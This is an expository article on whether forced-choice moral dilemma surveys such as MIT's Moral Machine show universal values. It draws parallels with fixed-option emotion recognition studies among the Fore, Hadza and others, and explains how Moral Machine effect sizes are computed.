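# Forced-choice moral dilemma studies such as the Moral Machine as evidence of universal values

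## What forced-choice moral studies ask and what is inferred from them

Forced-choice moral dilemma studies are surveys in which people read about an emergency that will kill someone and choose which of two outcomes should happen. Psychologists use them to measure moral preferences, and some researchers treat the results as evidence of values shared across cultures. The best known is the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the MIT Media Lab opened in 2016 to learn how the public wants self-driving cars to behave in unavoidable accidents. Researchers have since given similar dilemmas to language models.

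*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) illustrates its site with a scenario in which a self-driving car's brakes have failed. Two elderly men and an elderly woman are on the crossing ahead, against a "do not cross" signal. The car will kill all three if it stays on course, but if it swerves it will kill its own passengers, who are a man, a woman and a boy. The visitor sees the two outcomes as pictures, with the question "What should the self-driving car do?", and clicks one of them. Each session has thirteen dilemmas. The groups range from one to five characters, who include children, doctors, criminals and pets. Whichever group the car hits is certain to die.

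### The trolley problem

The task descends from the trolley problem, a family of thought experiments in moral philosophy. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one narrow track to another, with five men working on the first and one man on the second. Foot compared the driver with a judge who can stop a murderous riot only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. In both cases one person would die in place of five, and Foot asked why most of us would tell the driver to steer but would be appalled if the judge framed the man. One answer is the doctrine of double effect, which holds that a person may sometimes cause, as a foreseen side effect, a harm that it would be wrong to intend. Foot came to prefer the explanation that the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty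 to aid them. The driver must injure somebody whatever he does, whereas the judge would be injuring one person in order to aid others.

In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) gave the decision to a bystander, who can throw a switch to turn the trolley away from five people and onto one. Thomson thought the bystander is morally permitted to do this, and asked why a surgeon is not permitted to cut up one healthy visitor to save five patients who need organs.

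Psychologists have turned these cases into standard survey items. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) uses three versions, in which an empty boxcar is rolling out of control towards five people. In Switch, a man in blue can flip a switch that diverts the boxcar to a side track, where it will hit one person. In Footbridge, he stands on a bridge over the track next to a large person, and can push that person into the boxcar's path, which will slow it down and save the five. Acting kills one person and saves five in both versions, but the death is a side effect in Switch and the means of saving the five in Footbridge. Footbridge also requires the man to use force on somebody with his own hands. The third version, Loop, separates these two differences. Its side track curves back towards the five, so the boxcar would still hit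 them if the one person's body didn't stop it, but nobody has to push anyone.

Foot and Thomson used such cases to test principles. They took a judgment they expected most readers to share, then changed a detail of the case to find out which principle could explain the change in judgment. Survey researchers count answers, and they also tend to ask a different question. Thomson asked whether turning the trolley is morally permissible. Everyone Thomson had asked about the driver's case said that it is, but some also said that morality requires it, and others would not go that far. In a footnote, Thomson added that the philosopher John Taurek might reject both views and tell the driver to flip a coin. Participants in the Moral Machine's trolley survey answer "What should the man in blue do?" by choosing between two pictures. Those who think he must flip the switch and those who think he merely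 may are likely to click the same picture, and neither picture shows him flipping a coin to decide.

### Forced choice and response format

A forced choice is a question that people must answer by picking one of the options supplied, with no way to say "neither", "equal" or "undecided". A response format is the form an answer can take, such as a choice between two or three options, a rating, a slider, a ranking or free text. Any format lets respondents express some opinions but not others, which is harmless as long as researchers claim no more than the format can record. It becomes a problem when the answers show a format artifact, which is a pattern that comes from the response format and not from what respondents perceive or value.

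Researchers can test whether the two-option format affects the results by keeping the scenario fixed and changing the answers they accept. If a strong majority for one group shrinks to a minority once people may also answer "treat them equally", the two-option question had produced at least part of that majority. But a third option can be ambiguous. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024) point out in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* that "equally" might mean impartiality, where the victims' personal characteristics are ignored, or it might mean choosing at random. Impartiality alone does not settle who lives, so the car still needs another rule, such as staying in its lane. They add that some respondents might want an option to hand the decision to somebody else, such as experts.

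Answers on the Moral Machine are also stated preferences, which researchers infer from replies to hypothetical questions rather than from conduct. This concern is separate from the response format. A survey with ten carefully worded options would still collect stated preferences, and a driver in a real emergency may have as few options as a Moral Machine user.

### From a click to a rule for machines

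The inference from such data to the design of an AI system has five steps:

1. People click an option.
2. The click shows a preference.
3. The preference reflects a value.
4. People across cultures share the value.
5. An AI should follow it.

For a click to count as an answer, the person must at least have taken in the dilemma the researchers meant to show. In the scenario with the three elderly pedestrians, the "do not cross" signal is part of a picture, and the full written description appears only if the visitor clicks a button. Someone who overlooks the signal is answering a question about age and passengers, but the researchers will still treat the answer as one about law-breaking too.

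A click shows a preference only if the person favors the chosen outcome over the other because of the feature under study. A single dilemma cannot establish that this was the reason. Edmond Awad, one of the Moral Machine's creators, presented an example to a seminar at MIT's science journalism program (KSJ, 2018). A car with failed brakes can avoid a person who is crossing legally by swerving into the opposite lane, where it will hit two jaywalkers. A visitor who keeps the car in its lane may be counting lives, or may believe that a car should never swerve into people. Awad and colleagues therefore vary the features at random across very many dilemmas and estimate each feature's average effect on choices. They also accept that some visitors may have followed a simple rule, such as always letting the car go straight ahead.

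Random variation does not help when a respondent has no preference between the two outcomes, or when their favorite is missing. A click on A rather than B is evidence only that the person likes A at least as much as B. They may think A is clearly right, or they may be indifferent and have clicked the nearer picture to move on. The click also gives no information about a third outcome, C. Someone who would most like the car to choose by lot, and only slightly prefers A to B, leaves the same record as someone who firmly believes in A. For this reason, Paulo and colleagues suspect that the Moral Machine measures "somewhat forced preferences."

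Inferring a value from a preference requires still more evidence. A value here is a standard that a person would apply to other cases and stand by after some thought. Many people who would turn the trolley to save five would not, in Thomson's surgeon case, take one person's organs to save five, so their answer about the trolley cannot rest on a general commitment to saving the greater number. Whatever value lies behind it is narrower or more complicated, and finding its limits takes several cases. A value also requires reflection, and the philosopher John Harris, whom Paulo and colleagues quote, dismissed the Moral Machine's data as "ill informed, unconsidered preferences", given as if in a computer game. Paulo and colleagues answer that research has not shown professional philosophers' intuitions to be more reliable than laypeople's. That is a fair reply to anyone who would leave the matter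 to philosophers, but it does not show that quick answers are considered views. Showing that would require evidence that people keep to their answers when they have time to think or when the case changes slightly.

To claim that people across cultures share a value, researchers need respondents who resemble the populations they represent and a question that means the same thing in each place. Researchers can translate the words, but it is harder to be sure that a red signal at a crossing means the same thing in a city where pedestrians obey it as in one where they don't.

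The claim that an AI should follow a shared value is moral or political, and survey data alone cannot establish it. Awad and colleagues support it mainly by arguing that if the public rejects the principles built into self-driving cars, people will not buy the cars or tolerate them on the roads, and even perfect agreement among ethicists would then be useless. They write that public preferences need not be the primary arbiter of policy. Yet they also go well beyond the argument about acceptance when they describe machine ethics as a chance for a community to decide what it believes to be right, and to make sure that machines "unerringly follow these moral preferences".

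In *The Immoral Machine*, Harris (2019) attacked the stronger reading, reconstructing the argument in four stages: find out what "public morality" prefers, claim on that basis that the public accepts the chosen solutions, treat the agreement as a moral license, and take the license as permission to program vehicles to spare some people and condemn others. Harris thought the experiment fails at every stage. His version begins later than the five steps above because it starts from public morality, and most of what could go wrong with the response format happens before that point. Paulo and colleagues take a middle position on license. They hold that majority opinion has a proper place in lawmaking within constitutional limits but loses its authority when a majority votes to sacrifice an identifiable minority, as when a mostly elderly population votes to save the elderly. A value could therefore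 pass the first four tests and still be one that a machine ought not to act on. For example, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving ruled out any distinction between victims by age, regardless of public preference.

### Three meanings of "universal"

Even if every click expressed a real preference, calling that preference universal could mean quite different things. Suppose researchers ask people in three countries, X, Y and Z, whether a car should spare a younger group or an older one. In X, 55 percent choose the younger group, in Y 70 percent, and in Z 90 percent.

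Most people in each of the three countries prefer to spare the young, but the majorities differ in size. A rule that spares the young would go against the preference of 45% of people in X and 10% in Z, so a government in X could hardly consider the matter settled.

Universality might also mean that people everywhere would bring up age unprompted if someone described the accident and asked what the car should do. The three percentages don't measure that, because the question mentioned age and gave respondents nothing else to choose by. Even respondents who would never have raised age had to answer in terms of it.

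The figures also do not show how many people had a preference. Suppose a fraction *f* of respondents firmly favor the younger group and everyone else picks at random. The share choosing the younger group is then *f* + (1 − *f*)/2. Only 10 percent of respondents in X would need a firm view to produce its 55 percent, compared with 40 percent in Y to produce 70 and 80 percent in Z to produce 90. But X's figure would be the same if everyone there had a firm view and the country were split 55 to 45, so answers to a two-option question do not distinguish a nearly indifferent country from a sharply divided one.

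Assuming that undecided respondents pick at random is also more favorable to the claim of universal values, because they may follow a cue instead. If undecided people in all three countries base their choice on the one difference the question mentions, and guess that sparing the young is the expected answer, they will push every country's figure in the same direction. The shared direction would then be partly an artifact of the format, and adding more countries would only make it look more secure.

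Published claims use "universal" in different senses. The 2018 paper by Awad and colleagues says that for machine ethics to be "truly universal", all people in all countries should share the preferences, a standard that even Z, with its 90 percent, would not meet. The 2020 paper by Awad and colleagues separates two questions: whether people in every country accept the sacrifice more readily in Switch than in Loop and in Loop than in Footbridge, and how much acceptance differs between countries. The first is a question about direction, but an unusual one, because two countries can rank the three cases identically even if most people in one approve of the push in Footbridge and most people in the other condemn it.

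Emotion researchers made a claim of universality based on tasks in which people matched faces to a short list of supplied words. Later studies with other response formats found less agreement. Moral dilemma studies base a similar claim on an even shorter list, and researchers can also test it by using other response formats.

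## How fixed answer options inflated agreement in emotion research

For much of the twentieth century, researchers disagreed about whether facial expressions mean the same thing everywhere. Margaret Mead and other anthropologists argued that facial expressions, like spoken languages, differ between cultures. Matsumoto and Wilson (2022), in *A Half-Century Assessment of the Study of Culture and Emotion*, trace the modern case for universality to studies that the psychologists Paul Ekman and Carroll Izard began in the 1960s. Silvan Tomkins advised both men but told neither about the other. Ekman (1993) recalled that he was unhappy to discover this, but that it was good for science because the two had replicated each other's work independently.

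The universality thesis holds that people everywhere read certain facial configurations as the same emotions, usually listed as anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. In the studies that supported it, participants normally matched photographs of posed faces to a few words or stories. Psychologists have since found that several features of this task raise agreement, whether or not people recognize the emotion.

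### The studies among the Fore and the Dani

People in Japan or Brazil could have learned from films what an American scowl means, so Ekman, Sorenson and Friesen also tested people who had seen much less Western media. In *Pan-Cultural Elements in Facial Displays of Emotion* (1969), they showed photographs to members of the Fore of New Guinea and the Sadong of Borneo, who chose an emotion word for each face from a short list. The researchers concluded that people in both literate and preliterate cultures chose the predicted emotion, although agreement was higher in the literate samples.

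The figures, reproduced in Penn State's textbook chapter *Basic Emotion Theory and Social Constructivist Theory*, are more mixed than this conclusion suggests. Between 82 and 99 percent of Fore and Sadong participants called the smiling face happy. But Fore participants who answered in their own language most often called the surprised face fearful (45 percent) and the sad face angry (56 percent), both of which the researchers counted as wrong.

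The Fore in that sample were relatively Westernized. In 1971 Ekman and Friesen reported a larger study of 189 Fore adults and 130 children that replaced the word list with stories. The experimenter told a short story, for example that a man's child had died and he felt very sad. Adults then picked the matching face from three photographs, and children picked from two. The method dates from the 1920s and suits people who cannot read or who find laboratory tasks strange. Ekman also used it with 34 Dani adults in western New Guinea.

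Most Fore adults chose the predicted face for most stories. The scores ran from 86 to 100 percent for happiness and from 82 to 87 percent for anger. The fear story described someone alone in a house without a knife, axe or bow, with a wild pig standing in the doorway. Here the result depended heavily on the other two photographs:

| Other two faces shown | Adults tested | Chose the fear face |
|---|---|---|
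| Sadness, disgust | 31 | 87% |
| Anger, happiness | 35 | 86% |
| Disgust, happiness | 26 | 85% |
| Anger, disgust | 92 | 64% |
| Surprise, disgust | 31 | 52% |
| Surprise, happiness | 65 | 48% |
| Surprise, sadness | 57 | 28% |

Random guessing would be correct 33 percent of the time. A researcher who had used only the first three combinations would have reported that the Fore recognize fear almost as well as Americans do, while one who had used only the last would have reported that they do not recognize it at all. Penn State treats the children's scores of 88 to 100 percent on the fear story as support for an evolutionary account, but the children chose between only two faces, and the alternative to the fear face was never surprise.

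It is also uncertain which response format was used to collect some of the founding data. In 1975 Sorenson published results for the Sadong that match the 1969 figures exactly, down to the pattern of errors, but described a task in which people supplied their own words. Gendron, Hoemann and colleagues (2020) point out this discrepancy in *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* and add that Ekman later indicated he had not used such a task.

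### Scoring well by reading only pleasantness

Researchers usually compare scores on these tasks with chance, the score expected from random answers, which is easy to beat. The psychologist James Russell, a long-standing critic of the universality thesis, observes that nobody expects people to interpret faces at random. He argues in *Moving on from the Basic Emotion Theory of Facial Expressions* (2015) that a score above chance is therefore compatible with many explanations.

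Suppose a viewer can tell only whether a face looks pleasant or unpleasant. She hears that a woman's child has died and must choose between a photograph of a pout and one of a smile. She will always pick the pout and score 100 percent, while random guessing would score 50. With three photographs, one smiling and two unpleasant, she will be right half the time, while random guessing would be right 33 percent of the time.

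A participant who cannot tell one negative emotion from another can still score above chance when she chooses from a list of words. Four of the six usual labels are clearly negative: anger, disgust, fear and sadness. Shown a scowl, she rules out happiness and surprise and guesses among the other four, so she is right 25 percent of the time, compared with 16.7 percent by chance. In 200 answers, she would get about 50 right, while random picking would give about 33, and that difference would be statistically significant on a standard test.

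The Fore adults did more than judge pleasantness. When they had to pick the fear face from a set that also showed anger and disgust, pleasantness alone would have given 33 percent correct, and they scored 64 percent. They chose the sad face over anger and fear 81 percent of the time. A viewer who also noticed how agitated each face looked could pick out the sad face, since sadness is the calm one of the three, but could not tell fear from anger that way.

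Gendron and colleagues measured directly how much a face's pleasantness contributed to people's choices. They studied Hadza hunter-gatherers in northern Tanzania and a comparison group in the United States. Each participant heard a short story that named an emotion and chose between two faces. In some trials, the wrong face differed from the right one in both pleasantness and arousal (how activated or calm it looks). In others, the two faces matched on both, as when a scowl appeared beside a fearful gasp.

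Hadza participants had an estimated 80.4 percent probability of choosing the predicted face when the two faces differed on both dimensions, and 63.8 percent when they matched. The American figures were 90.2 and 87.2 percent. Because half of all guesses succeed, these percentages understate the change. The usual correction subtracts the chance rate and divides by one minus the chance rate, which gives a drop from about 61 to 28 percent for the Hadza and from 80 to 74 percent for the Americans.

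So more than half of the Hadza's apparent success came from a cue that does not help tell one unpleasant emotion from another. With matched faces, Hadza participants still chose the fear face 72 percent of the time and the anger face 61 percent, both above chance, but their 59 percent for disgust was not reliably above chance. Among those with no schooling and little Swahili, only fear stayed above chance, at 65 percent. Gendron and colleagues note that even this might not be emotion recognition, since people may match a story about danger to a wide-eyed face because someone in danger would be looking hard.

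### Missing answers, leftover answers and supplied words

If a list of emotions has no "none of these" option, people have to give every face an emotion, even a neutral one. *The Relationship Among Expressions, Labels, and Descriptions of Contempt* (Matsumoto and Ekman, 2004) describes an experiment in which Wagner showed British participants neutral faces among emotional ones. One group chose from seven emotion words and called the neutral faces contemptuous 70.4 percent of the time. Another group had the same words plus "none of these", and chose that option for the neutral faces 90.5 percent of the time. Without the second group, the first group's answers would have seemed to show strong agreement about what contempt looks like.

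A short list can also lead most people to choose a label that researchers consider wrong. Matsumoto and Ekman's standard photograph set includes faces that they classify as angry. Most people called such faces contemptuous when given one list, disgusted when given another, and frustrated when given a third. When the options included both "anger" and "frustration", only 12.5 percent on average chose anger. Either the faces do show anger and most people were wrong each time, or they don't and the high agreement on "anger" in earlier studies was an artifact of the answer format.

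Process of elimination means choosing an option because the others have been ruled out. If a participant matches six faces to six labels, recognizes four of the faces, and avoids using any label twice, two labels remain for the other two faces. A guess then gets each of those faces right 50 percent of the time, three times the nominal chance level of one in six, and the expected score is five out of six.

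Russell, DiGirolamo and Nelson tested whether people choose answers by elimination by adding a nonsense word, "pax", to the list. After matching several standard faces with standard words, both children and adults chose "pax" as the emotion on an unfamiliar face. No one could have known what a pax face looks like, so the agreement must have come from the task. Russell concludes that elimination may explain the high scores for some emotion labels but not all.

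Evidence on the contempt face is more mixed. In one of Russell's experiments, people who saw only that face most often labeled it disgust, while people who saw it after six other faces most often labeled it contempt. Ekman, O'Sullivan and Matsumoto then tested 42 Americans, who preferred "contempt" whichever face had come before. Matsumoto and Ekman also fairly object that choosing by elimination should raise agreement, yet English speakers agree less about contempt than about the other emotions.

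Repetition gives people a chance to learn the answers during the experiment. In 2010 Sauter and colleagues reported that the Himba of Namibia could match sounds such as cries and laughs to emotion stories. Hoemann, Crittenden and colleagues (2018) note in *Context Facilitates Performance on a Classic Cross-Cultural Emotion Perception Task* that participants listened to each story, several times if necessary, until they could explain the intended emotion in their own words. They then answered a run of trials about the same emotion, so after the sadness story one sound was always a cry while the other varied. Anyone who noticed that cries kept recurring could choose them.

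Sauter and colleagues defend the explanation stage as crucial because a person who has misunderstood the story cannot answer the question. But when another team left out that stage and put the trials in random order, Himba participants did better than chance only when the two sounds differed in pleasantness. The team made both changes at once, so the comparison does not show which one mattered.

The words and stories also lead people to interpretations that might not have occurred to anyone otherwise. When Carroll and Russell gave people stories about other feelings, they readily called scowling faces "determined" or "puzzled", wide-eyed faces "hopeful" and gasping faces "pained". Surrounding information can even override the face. In another of their experiments, observers who learned that a person was in an infuriating situation judged the person angry even though the face showed the standard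 fear expression.

In *Is there universal recognition of emotion from facial expression?* (1994), Russell reviewed the cross-cultural studies and objected to their preselected photographs of posed faces, their forced-choice format and their practice of showing each person many faces. Posed faces are clearer than most expressions people see in life. Russell reports that scores "plummet" with spontaneous expressions, and cites a study by Gaspar and Esteves, who filmed three-year-olds during emotional episodes. The standard facial configuration for each emotion appeared in 27 percent of cases for joy, 11 percent for fear, 5 percent for surprise and none for anger.

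Photo selection also affects comparisons between populations, including those made by critics of the universality thesis. Gendron and colleagues used only photographs on which at least 75 percent of American raters had agreed. This practically guaranteed a high American score, so selection created some of the gap between Americans and Hadza. Selection does not explain why the Hadza did worse when the wrong face was as unpleasant as the right one, because that comparison is within one population.

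### Made-up sounds as a control

Hoemann and colleagues approached the problem from the other direction. They kept the standard task, with all its features, and applied it to emotions that nobody considers universal. They chose six categories that have no one-word English name:

- *Gigil*, from the Philippines, is an overwhelming urge to squeeze something cute.
- *Glückschmerz*, from Germany, is displeasure at another person's good fortune.
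- *Greng jai*, from Thailand, is reluctance to accept help that would burden the helper.
- *Itoshii*, from Japan, is bittersweet longing for an absent loved one.
- *Lajja*, from India, is respectful restraint or playful shame.
- *Liget*, from the Ilongot of the Philippines, is the energy and focus of pursuing a challenge.

They then invented a vocal sound for each and made 60 recordings of speakers producing these sounds. Before the main task, they asked participants to describe some of the sounds in their own words. People within each culture agreed little with one another, and they often used the same description for several sounds.

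The main task followed Sauter's procedure. Participants heard a one- or two-sentence story, such as one about somebody who sees a chubby baby, wants to squeeze it and feels *gigil*. They explained how the person felt, then heard two sounds and chose the one that fitted. Each category had five trials in a row, for a total of thirty, and guessing gave a 50 percent chance of success on each trial.

The study tested 55 Hadza, 34 Chinese and 42 American participants, and each group scored above chance overall. The Hadza data were about 188 times more likely if participants were performing above chance than if they were guessing. But the Hadza reliably beat chance on only three of the six categories (*gigil*, *itoshii* and *liget*), while the Chinese did so on four and the Americans on all six.

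The experiment works as a control for false positives, like running a medical test on samples known to be free of the disease. If some of those samples come back positive, a positive result from a patient is not enough for a diagnosis. The experimenters had made up the pairing of sound and emotion, so participants could not have inherited it or learned it from their culture. The task still produced the result that researchers had been treating as evidence of universality.

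The *lajja* trials show how the explanation stage can raise agreement by removing people who understand an emotion differently. Participants heard a story about someone who makes a small mistake and acts playful about it, and many said the person felt bad. This counted as a misunderstanding because *lajja* is a pleasant feeling in the Indian community it comes from. People who kept giving such answers were excluded from the analysis for that category, which left twelve Hadza, ten Americans and no Chinese participants.

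The control has limits because Hoemann and colleagues designed each new sound to suit its emotion. Participants may have recognized energy or tenderness in a sound and reasoned from there. Familiar emotions could also have helped, since most Hadza who put their own word to the *gigil* story called it happiness, and most who did so for the *itoshii* story called it sadness. Hoemann and colleagues reply that if people can reach the expected answer by combining ideas they already have, they could have done so in the original studies too. That is a convincing objection to the method, but less convincing as evidence that anger or fear is not universal, because someone could believe that both are universal and still expect people to guess which sound goes with a cute baby.

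Hadza participants chose the intended sound for *liget* 58 percent of the time, against a chance level of 50 percent. An error of that size is enough to discredit "above chance" as a standard of proof, but it cannot by itself account for a score of 81 percent with three faces to choose from. Hoemann and colleagues also did not vary the features of the task separately, so the experiment shows their combined false-positive effect but not how much each feature adds.

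### What remains when people use their own words

The most direct way to remove the influence of answer options is to let people respond without them. Researchers commonly grade agreement with the predicted emotion as weak below 40 percent, moderate from 40 to 70 percent, and strong above that. Between 1969 and 1975, tasks with supplied words or stories gave moderate to strong support for the universality thesis in small societies. Support is considerably weaker when people name the emotions themselves or sort faces into piles.

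However, fixed answer options do not guarantee agreement. Gendron and colleagues count eleven experiments in small societies since 2008. Four had results consistent with universality, and three of those used fixed options. But some of the other seven experiments also used fixed options and found substantial variation.

In a free-labeling study, 43 Hadza and 45 American adults looked at six posed faces and said what each person was feeling. Americans gave the expected emotion word or a synonym 73 percent of the time, and the Hadza 24 percent. The Hadza rate varied widely by face. About two-thirds called the scowl angry and 44 percent called the smile happy, but only 7 percent called the gasping face fearful and nobody called the wrinkled nose disgusted. The Hadza also often used their word for anger to describe other unpleasant faces, so they linked it to the scowl less specifically than the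 two-thirds figure suggests.

Many Hadza described what the face was doing instead of naming a feeling. Action words such as "crying" or "looking" appeared in 49 percent of their answers and 6 percent of the Americans'. For the pouting face, 42 percent of the Hadza said "crying". A supporter of universality could reasonably say that someone who answers "crying" to a pout has understood sadness well enough. Gendron and colleagues reply that the Hadza also used "crying" for the wrinkled nose, and that an action word does not imply any particular emotion.

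Fixed answer options inflate agreement, but free labeling lowers it when people can recognize something and have no ready word for it. Gendron and colleagues found only 21 clear terms for mental states in a Hadza dictionary, while English has hundreds for emotions alone. English speakers have the same difficulty with contempt. Matsumoto and Ekman gave American students a story about an acquaintance bragging of something he had not done, and on average 64 percent matched it to the contempt faces. When asked to name the feeling in that story, the students most often wrote "annoyed", and only 13 percent of the answers were words related to contempt. The true level of shared recognition therefore probably lies between the free-labeling and forced-choice results.

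The distinction between pleasant and unpleasant faces, which is broader than the six emotions, holds up best across answer formats. People in several small societies rarely confuse the two, whether they sort, label or choose. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea rated the pleasantness and arousal of spontaneous Fore expressions much as Americans did, even though the two groups named different emotions. Trobrianders also commonly read the gasping face, the standard expression of fear, as a sign that the person is about to attack.

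Russell calls this position minimal universality. It holds that people everywhere perceive whether someone feels good or bad (pleasantness) and whether they are energized or calm (arousal), while more specific emotion categories vary with language and culture. This would explain why people beat chance on tasks with emotion words, since every such word indicates something about both dimensions. But the evidence is better for pleasantness than for arousal. In the two-face experiment, Hadza participants did no better when the faces differed in arousal alone (62.0 percent) than when they matched on both dimensions (63.8 percent). Russell also concedes that he had expected the face to determine whether observers judge a feeling to be pleasant, and that later experiments showed context had a stronger effect even on that judgment.

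### The case for the defense

Defenders of the universality thesis have also changed the response format, and they have often still found agreement. In *The forced-choice paradigm and the perception of facial expressions of emotion* (2001), Frank and Stennett added the option "none of these terms are correct". People still agreed on the predicted labels more often than expected by chance. They no longer agreed on incorrect labels, and they chose "none" when they saw a novel expression. Adding four more emotion words did not change the pattern. Frank and Stennett accepted that the original format may have been prone to artificial agreement and regarded the extra option as a remedy.

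Matsumoto and Ekman obtained a similar result for contempt, which is a hard case because the word is rare in everyday English. They showed 64 faces to 120 students in San Francisco and offered nine options (seven emotion words, "neutral" and "other"). "Contempt" was the most common answer for all eight contempt faces. On average, 45.9 percent of the answers for these faces were "contempt" and another 21 percent were "neutral". The students called the neutral faces neutral 92 percent of the time and contemptuous only 2 percent, so the false agreement in Wagner's experiment did not recur.

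These are good answers to the charge that people chose emotion words only because they had to choose something. They are weaker against the objections about pleasantness and supplied vocabulary, because a viewer with an exit option can still guess among the negative words. The students in San Francisco had also mostly grown up in the United States, so they could have learned there which word goes with which face.

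According to Ekman, Izard found in his early work that people in different literate cultures still agreed about most of the emotions when they chose their own words. This weakens any claim that the word list alone created the agreement. The agreement could still have come from either human nature or contact between literate cultures, which is why researchers went to New Guinea.

Some evidence for universality does not depend on choosing between faces. Matsumoto and Wilson cite a 1972 study in which Friesen filmed Americans and Japanese as they watched distressing films of surgery. The two groups made similar expressions of disgust, fear, sadness and anger when alone, and less similar ones when an experimenter was in the room. The flaws of a matching task cannot have produced those expressions. But two industrialized countries are a narrow basis for a claim about everyone, and the study of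 what faces people make does not show that observers read them alike.

The dispute has since moved beyond whether emotional expressions are simply universal or not. Matsumoto and Wilson hold that universality and cultural difference coexist, and that spontaneous expression and perception vary less across cultures than attitudes and beliefs about emotion do. *Representations of facial expressions since Darwin* reports that some researchers recognize more than six universal expressions, some fewer, and some none. It also reports that normal adults score about 80 percent on a widely used set of photographs. A score of 60 percent in another culture should be compared with that figure, since no population reaches 100.

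### Tests for other fixed-option claims

Not every fault of the emotion tasks will carry over to moral dilemmas. Elimination works best when people use up a list of labels, and each Moral Machine dilemma presents a fresh pair of outcomes. There is also no predicted right answer for participants to learn. But a dilemma about a young and an old pedestrian, like a choice between a smile and a pout, still gives undecided people one obvious cue to follow. The history of emotion research suggests seven checks for a claim that people everywhere share a view because they chose the same option:

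1. Offer a way out, such as "none of these" or, in a moral dilemma, an equality option, and report how many people take it.
2. Include items that should produce no agreement. Neutral faces and invented emotions served this purpose. A dilemma study could use two groups that differ only in something trivial, such as the color of their coats, and see how large a majority appears anyway.
3. Calculate what someone would score by using only the crudest available cue, then choose options that make the cue useless. The designers of *The Meso-Expression Test (MET)*, a newer measure of emotion perception, do this by offering wrong answers that are plausible.
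4. Change the list while keeping the question the same. If the majority moves to whichever new option is nearest, the old majority depended on the list.
5. Compare each person's first answer with later ones, or give each person a single item, to detect learning and elimination.
6. Ask for an answer in people's own words before showing any options. High agreement here is strong evidence, while low agreement may only mean that people lack the words.
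7. Choose the items without first screening them for agreement in one population, or screen them in every population under study.

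## Mass online experiments: the Moral Machine and its trolley survey

The Moral Machine recorded 39.61 million decisions by more than two million people, whereas emotion researchers tested dozens or hundreds of people at a time. This scale let its designers vary many features of an accident at once and run several checks that the early emotion studies lacked, but they always gave people exactly two answers to choose from.

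### How the site generates a dilemma

Awad and colleagues built the dilemmas from nine factors. Six describe the characters: species, number, age, sex, fitness and social status. Each session has thirteen dilemmas, two for each of these six factors and one in which the program draws both groups completely at random. The other three factors, which vary across all the dilemmas, are whether the car has to swerve to spare a group, whether the characters are pedestrians or passengers, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally.

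To make an age dilemma, the program draws one to five pairs of characters, as Awad and colleagues explain in their supplement. The characters in each pair are the same sex but differ in age. All the younger characters go on one side and all the older ones on the other. For example, visitors might choose between a boy, a girl and a woman on one side and an elderly man, a woman and an elderly woman on the other. "Young" in the results therefore means the younger of two matched groups, and an adult woman can appear in either. Matching the groups keeps differences in size and sex from affecting the result, but it also leaves age as the most conspicuous difference on the screen.

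The program then determines which group the car will hit if it stays on course, whether one group is inside the car, and what the pedestrian signals show. These settings give 18 versions of each pairing and about 26 million possible dilemmas in all, not counting the completely random ones.

In dilemmas about number, the program puts the same group on both sides and adds one to four extra characters, which may include a cat, to one side. A visitor might have to choose whether to kill a man and a girl or a man, a girl and a doctor. Visitors never have to give up a child to save two adults, so these dilemmas test the preference for saving more lives in its easiest form.

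Visitors know exactly who everyone is and that the group the car hits will die. Awad and colleagues concede that this certainty is technologically unrealistic and say they needed it to keep the project manageable. The site's icons for injury and for an unknown outcome appear only in a separate mode where visitors design their own scenarios. Visitors see the two outcomes side by side on a computer or switch between them on a phone, then choose one or, if they accept neither, leave the site.

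### A large sample that chose itself

The visitors were volunteers who had come across a viral website. They came from 233 countries and territories and used the site in ten languages. Nearly 493,000 of them filled in an optional demographic survey. About 70 percent of these respondents were men, and most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. Awad and colleagues argue that this group resembles the tech-savvy people likely to buy driverless cars first. That may be true, but the people these cars will hit matter too, and many of them will never own one.

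Awad and colleagues tested how much the imbalance matters by reweighting the American answers to match census data on age, sex, income and education. Only the preference for sparing pedestrians changed much. The method assumes that people who chose to play the game answer as others of the same age, sex, income and education would. The researchers did this only for the United States, and note that the other 129 countries in their cross-country analysis would each need the same treatment.

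The large sample makes the estimates extremely precise. The standard error of the age effect is 0.0008, so another few million visitors of the same kind would almost certainly produce the same figure. However, a large sample does not correct an error that all the answers share.

### What an effect of 0.49 means

The Moral Machine is a conjoint experiment, a survey in which options differ in several randomly varied features so that researchers can estimate each feature's average effect on choice. The method is common in political science, where respondents choose between invented candidates. Its usual measure is the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which is the average change in the probability that people choose an option when one feature changes, taken over all the other features. For the Moral Machine, "choosing" a group means sparing it, so the age effect is:

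AMCE = (share of younger groups spared) − (share of older groups spared)

Each age dilemma has one younger and one older group, and the visitor spares exactly one of them. If visitors spare the younger group in a share *p* of these dilemmas, they spare the older group in 1 − *p*, and the AMCE is *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1. The reported age effect of 0.49 therefore means that visitors spared the younger group in 74.5 percent of these dilemmas and the older group in 25.5 percent. These are percentages of decisions, so they do not show how many people prefer the young.

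The size of an AMCE also depends on which groups the researchers pair. Suppose half the dilemmas had paired groups of the same age. Visitors would have to spare one of the two groups each time, so the overall share spared would be about 62 percent for younger groups and 38 percent for older ones. The AMCE would fall to about 0.25, even with visitors' preferences unchanged. Awad and colleagues later added some dilemmas of this kind but left them out of the main results. They expected that giving these dilemmas equal weight would halve the effects of age, sex, fitness, status and species and strengthen those of legality, swerving and being a passenger.

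That expectation matters for visitors who want the car to be impartial and fall back on a rule such as "never swerve". Over many dilemmas, they spare the young and the old about equally, so they count as having no preference in the age effect. Their rule shows up in the effect for staying on course, but the main results measure that effect only in dilemmas where the two groups also differ in another way that affects how people vote.

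### When the average and the majority disagree

Suppose 40 percent of people always spare pedestrians who are crossing legally, and the other 60 percent spare them only 45 percent of the time. If everyone answers the same number of dilemmas, the lawful pedestrians survive in 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.45 = 67 percent of them. The AMCE is then 0.67 − 0.33 = +0.34, which looks like a solid preference for sparing the lawful, although most people lean slightly the other way. The AMCE would be the same if everyone spared the lawful 67 percent of the time. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would need many answers from each visitor rather than more visitors, but one session has only two dilemmas about each characteristic.

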